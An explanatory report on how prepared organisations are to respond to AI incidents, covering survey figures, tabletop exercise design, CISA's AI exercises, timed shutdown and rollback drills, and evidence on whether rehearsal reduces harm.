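ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide in 2026. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% said their organisations ran no AI incident exercises and 8% said they ran regular ones. Another 17% included AI incidents in broader cybersecurity exercises, and 16% planned to start. These shares add up to 105%, probably because those planning to start also count among the 64%.

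*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a higher figure of 71%, but Hinton's breakdown shows that this is the figure for the 494 European respondents. Mascellino also reports that 3% of organisations had mature, formal runbooks (detailed instructions, much like playbooks) for AI incidents, and that 30% had not begun to address their response. These two figures are probably European as well, because others in the article match ISACA's European results.

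Hinton cautions that the gap in regular exercises, 5% in Europe against 8% worldwide, may be due to sampling. But the 8% includes the Europeans, and without them it would be about 9%. Random samples of this size would be unlikely to differ that much by chance alone. A more serious problem is that the respondents may not represent organisations in general, since several may share an employer and people who answer such surveys may be more interested in security than most.

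### A policy, a plan and a rehearsal

In its AI Pulse Poll, ISACA asked more than 3,400 people in auditing, governance, security, privacy and technology about AI policies and shutdown procedures. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38% had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. A separate ISACA article on the poll reports that only 12% had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

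| What the organisation has | Share of respondents | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% | 3,400 professionals worldwide |
| An AI incident playbook | At most 52% | 1,800 security professionals worldwide |
| A mature, formal runbook for AI incidents | 3% | Probably the 494 Europeans |
| A documented shutdown process, regularly tested | 12% | 3,400 professionals worldwide |
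| Regular AI incident exercises | 8% | 1,800 security professionals worldwide |

The rows come from different groups, so the differences between them don't show how many organisations stopped at each step. The gap between 52% and 3% comes largely from how the terms are defined, since a two-page draft could count as a playbook but hardly as a mature runbook.

In the AI Pulse Poll, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. An auditor may have no reason to know this, so the answer doesn't prove that the process is missing. It is more worrying if the person who has to order a shutdown doesn't know.

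Companies that sell security products and services report similar gaps. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers about cyberattacks in general, conducted by Sygnia, an incident response firm. Although 99% of organisations had a formal plan, 73% of the security leaders would not be fully ready to carry theirs out. But "not fully ready" includes people who are nearly ready, and Sygnia benefits if security leaders feel unprepared.

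Cohesity, which sells backup and recovery software, commissioned a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers in 12 countries. Hinton reports that 39% said their plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems, but only 3% said their plans suited threats from frontier AI, the most capable models. ISACA also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI courses and credentials.

These figures don't measure whether organisations are ready to deal with bias. The exercise scenarios ISACA lists are data exposure through AI systems (24% of AI-related exercises), AI-enabled phishing or fraud (23%) and misuse of generative AI by staff (21%). An employer could rehearse all three every year without knowing who is authorised to stop a hiring tool that rejects one group too often.

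### Designing and scoring a tabletop exercise

The logistics company with the biased hiring tool could rehearse that case in a 90-minute tabletop exercise. A facilitator would reveal the incident in stages to the deputy head of recruitment, a recruiter, a lawyer and someone from IT. Beforehand, the organisers would choose which decisions to test, then write the new information, known as injects, that will force the team to make them.

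| Minute | What the facilitator reveals | What the team has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The impact ratio is 0.70, with a z of 2.9. | Whether to stop automatic rejections |
| 15 | The head of recruitment is on a long flight. | Who can give the order instead |
| 30 | The supplier insists that the tool works as designed. | Whether to keep it paused without a known cause |
| 50 | A rejected applicant has gone to a newspaper. | What to tell all 596 rejected applicants |
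| 70 | Recruiters can still see the tool's scores. | How to keep them from repeating its decisions |

Hazard analysis can supply less obvious scenarios. In one method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts consider how each instruction that controls a system could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon. For an order to pause the hiring tool, this might suggest an exercise in which the order arrives just after the tool has sent a batch of rejections, or in which someone restarts the tool before recruiters have reread the files. If AI companies shared such scenarios with governments, the scenarios could inform response plans and exercises, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

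Observers note who made each decision, how long it took and whether the plan gave that person the authority to make it. A total score can mislead, because a team that completes nine of ten expected steps scores 90% even if the missing step is stopping the rejections. A better method is to name a few essential steps in advance and fail any team that misses one.

Running two teams at once makes the result easier to interpret. *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (2026) describes a classroom format in which teams sit at separate tables and work on the same tasks independently. If neither of the company's teams can work out who is allowed to stop the tool, the plan is probably unclear. If only one team is stuck, that team may need more training.

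*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) says that tabletop exercises are much lighter than technical exercises on simulated computer networks and also suit less technical staff, such as IT managers. But tabletop exercises leave much untested. The facilitator announces the problem, so nobody learns whether staff would have noticed it. The deputy can say "I would pause the tool" without finding out that her login has expired. Participants have also set aside time for the exercise, whereas a real alarm may go off when they are busiest.

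### The US government's AI exercises

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 AI experts attended, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). They met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and the companies taking part included OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

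Participants spent four hours working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and practising sharing information between organisations, according to CISA. They told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. They also worked on agreeing on vocabulary. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that companies new to this kind of cooperation needed to build a "baseline mutual understanding" with CISA's existing partners.

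CISA later held a second exercise and published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and what CISA may do with the information. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in the two exercises and helped shape the playbook. CISA was already preparing a playbook when it held the first exercise, so the publication doesn't show how much the exercises influenced the text. A list of passages that CISA rewrote because participants got stuck would be better evidence.

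In *Thoughts*, the commentator josephtlucas called the first exercise valuable and wanted more, but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. He suggested starting from what each party lacks. For example, a company that sees strange behaviour in a model it leases may need to know whether other customers have seen it too. An exercise on that question alone could test whether the developer would answer, and how soon.

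### Drills that measure time

When ISACA (2026) asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, 7% thought it would take longer and 56% did not know. In a technical drill, staff stop the system, restore an earlier version or take over its work, so the organization can measure how long this takes instead of guessing.

The logistics company can time a shutdown from the deputy's order until the last automatic rejection email goes out. It shouldn't stop timing when the screen shows that the tool is paused, because some emails may still be queued.

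How fast a shutdown needs to be depends on how quickly the system does harm. If a chatbot gives 60,000 answers an hour and one in 1,000 is harmful, an hour's delay adds 60 harmful answers. The hiring tool sends fewer than seven rejections a day, so an hour's delay hardly matters, and the company would gain more by noticing the problem a month earlier.

The company can practise a rollback by installing the earlier version on a separate computer, rescoring 100 saved applications and comparing the results with the original scores. If the scores differ, the supplier may have kept the old model but lost its settings.

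Moving the work to staff during a drill can reveal a shortage that a discussion would miss. Suppose the company has planned ten hours a week for recruiters to read about 62 applications at ten minutes each, but in the drill each application takes 14 minutes. The recruiters would finish about 43 a week, and after three months nearly 250 applicants would still be waiting.

A single successful drill is weak evidence of reliability. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 straight successes. A company can run 59 automated shutdown tests on a copy of the system, but 59 weeks of manual review would be impractical. It should repeat the drill after every major update, since a new version may not respond to the old shutdown switch.

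Staff usually know that a drill is coming. Red-team engagements, in which testers attack an organisation's real systems as an intruder would, can also test whether staff notice an attack. In August 2026, CISA described two such engagements that had very different results (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked standards for red-teaming AI systems second for cost-effectiveness, one place above response frameworks and playbooks, but this ranking reflects only their opinions. For the hiring tool, an equivalent test would add invented applications that create a gap between groups and measure how long staff take to report it. The testers must remove these applications before anyone offers an interview.

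### Whether rehearsal reduces harm

Hospitals have some of the most direct evidence, because they record what happens to each patient. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues, 2006) examines a maternity hospital in Bristol, England, that introduced a yearly course with practical emergency drills. The number of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The course also taught staff to interpret heart-rate recordings, so the drills alone may not explain the improvement.

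A larger, better-designed study was less encouraging. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomised the order in which 12 maternity units introduced a similar course. The trial found no clear reduction in the number of babies in poor condition. A programme that works where enthusiastic staff developed it may achieve less elsewhere.

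In cybersecurity, IBM, which sells security services, found in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2023* that breaches cost $1.49 million less on average at organisations with high levels of response planning and testing than at those with low levels. Organisations that rehearse more probably also spend more on other defences, so the difference may not be due to rehearsal. Borchers studied what predicts success in cybersecurity exercises, but not whether teams that do well in them later handle real attacks better.

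The maternity results fit technical drills better than discussions, because staff practised the physical tasks they would have to perform. They also practised for emergencies they would recognise within minutes. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, can reject people for months before anyone notices, and however well the team then responds, it still has those rejections to put right. Rehearsal may therefore help most with obvious, fast-spreading failures, such as a chatbot that starts giving dangerous advice.

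A government with many agencies could test this by copying the Scottish design. It would randomise the order in which agencies begin their drills, then measure the time from the first warning to the pause and count the wrong decisions made in between. Counting reported incidents would not work, because rehearsed staff may recognise and report more of them, making better-prepared agencies look worse.
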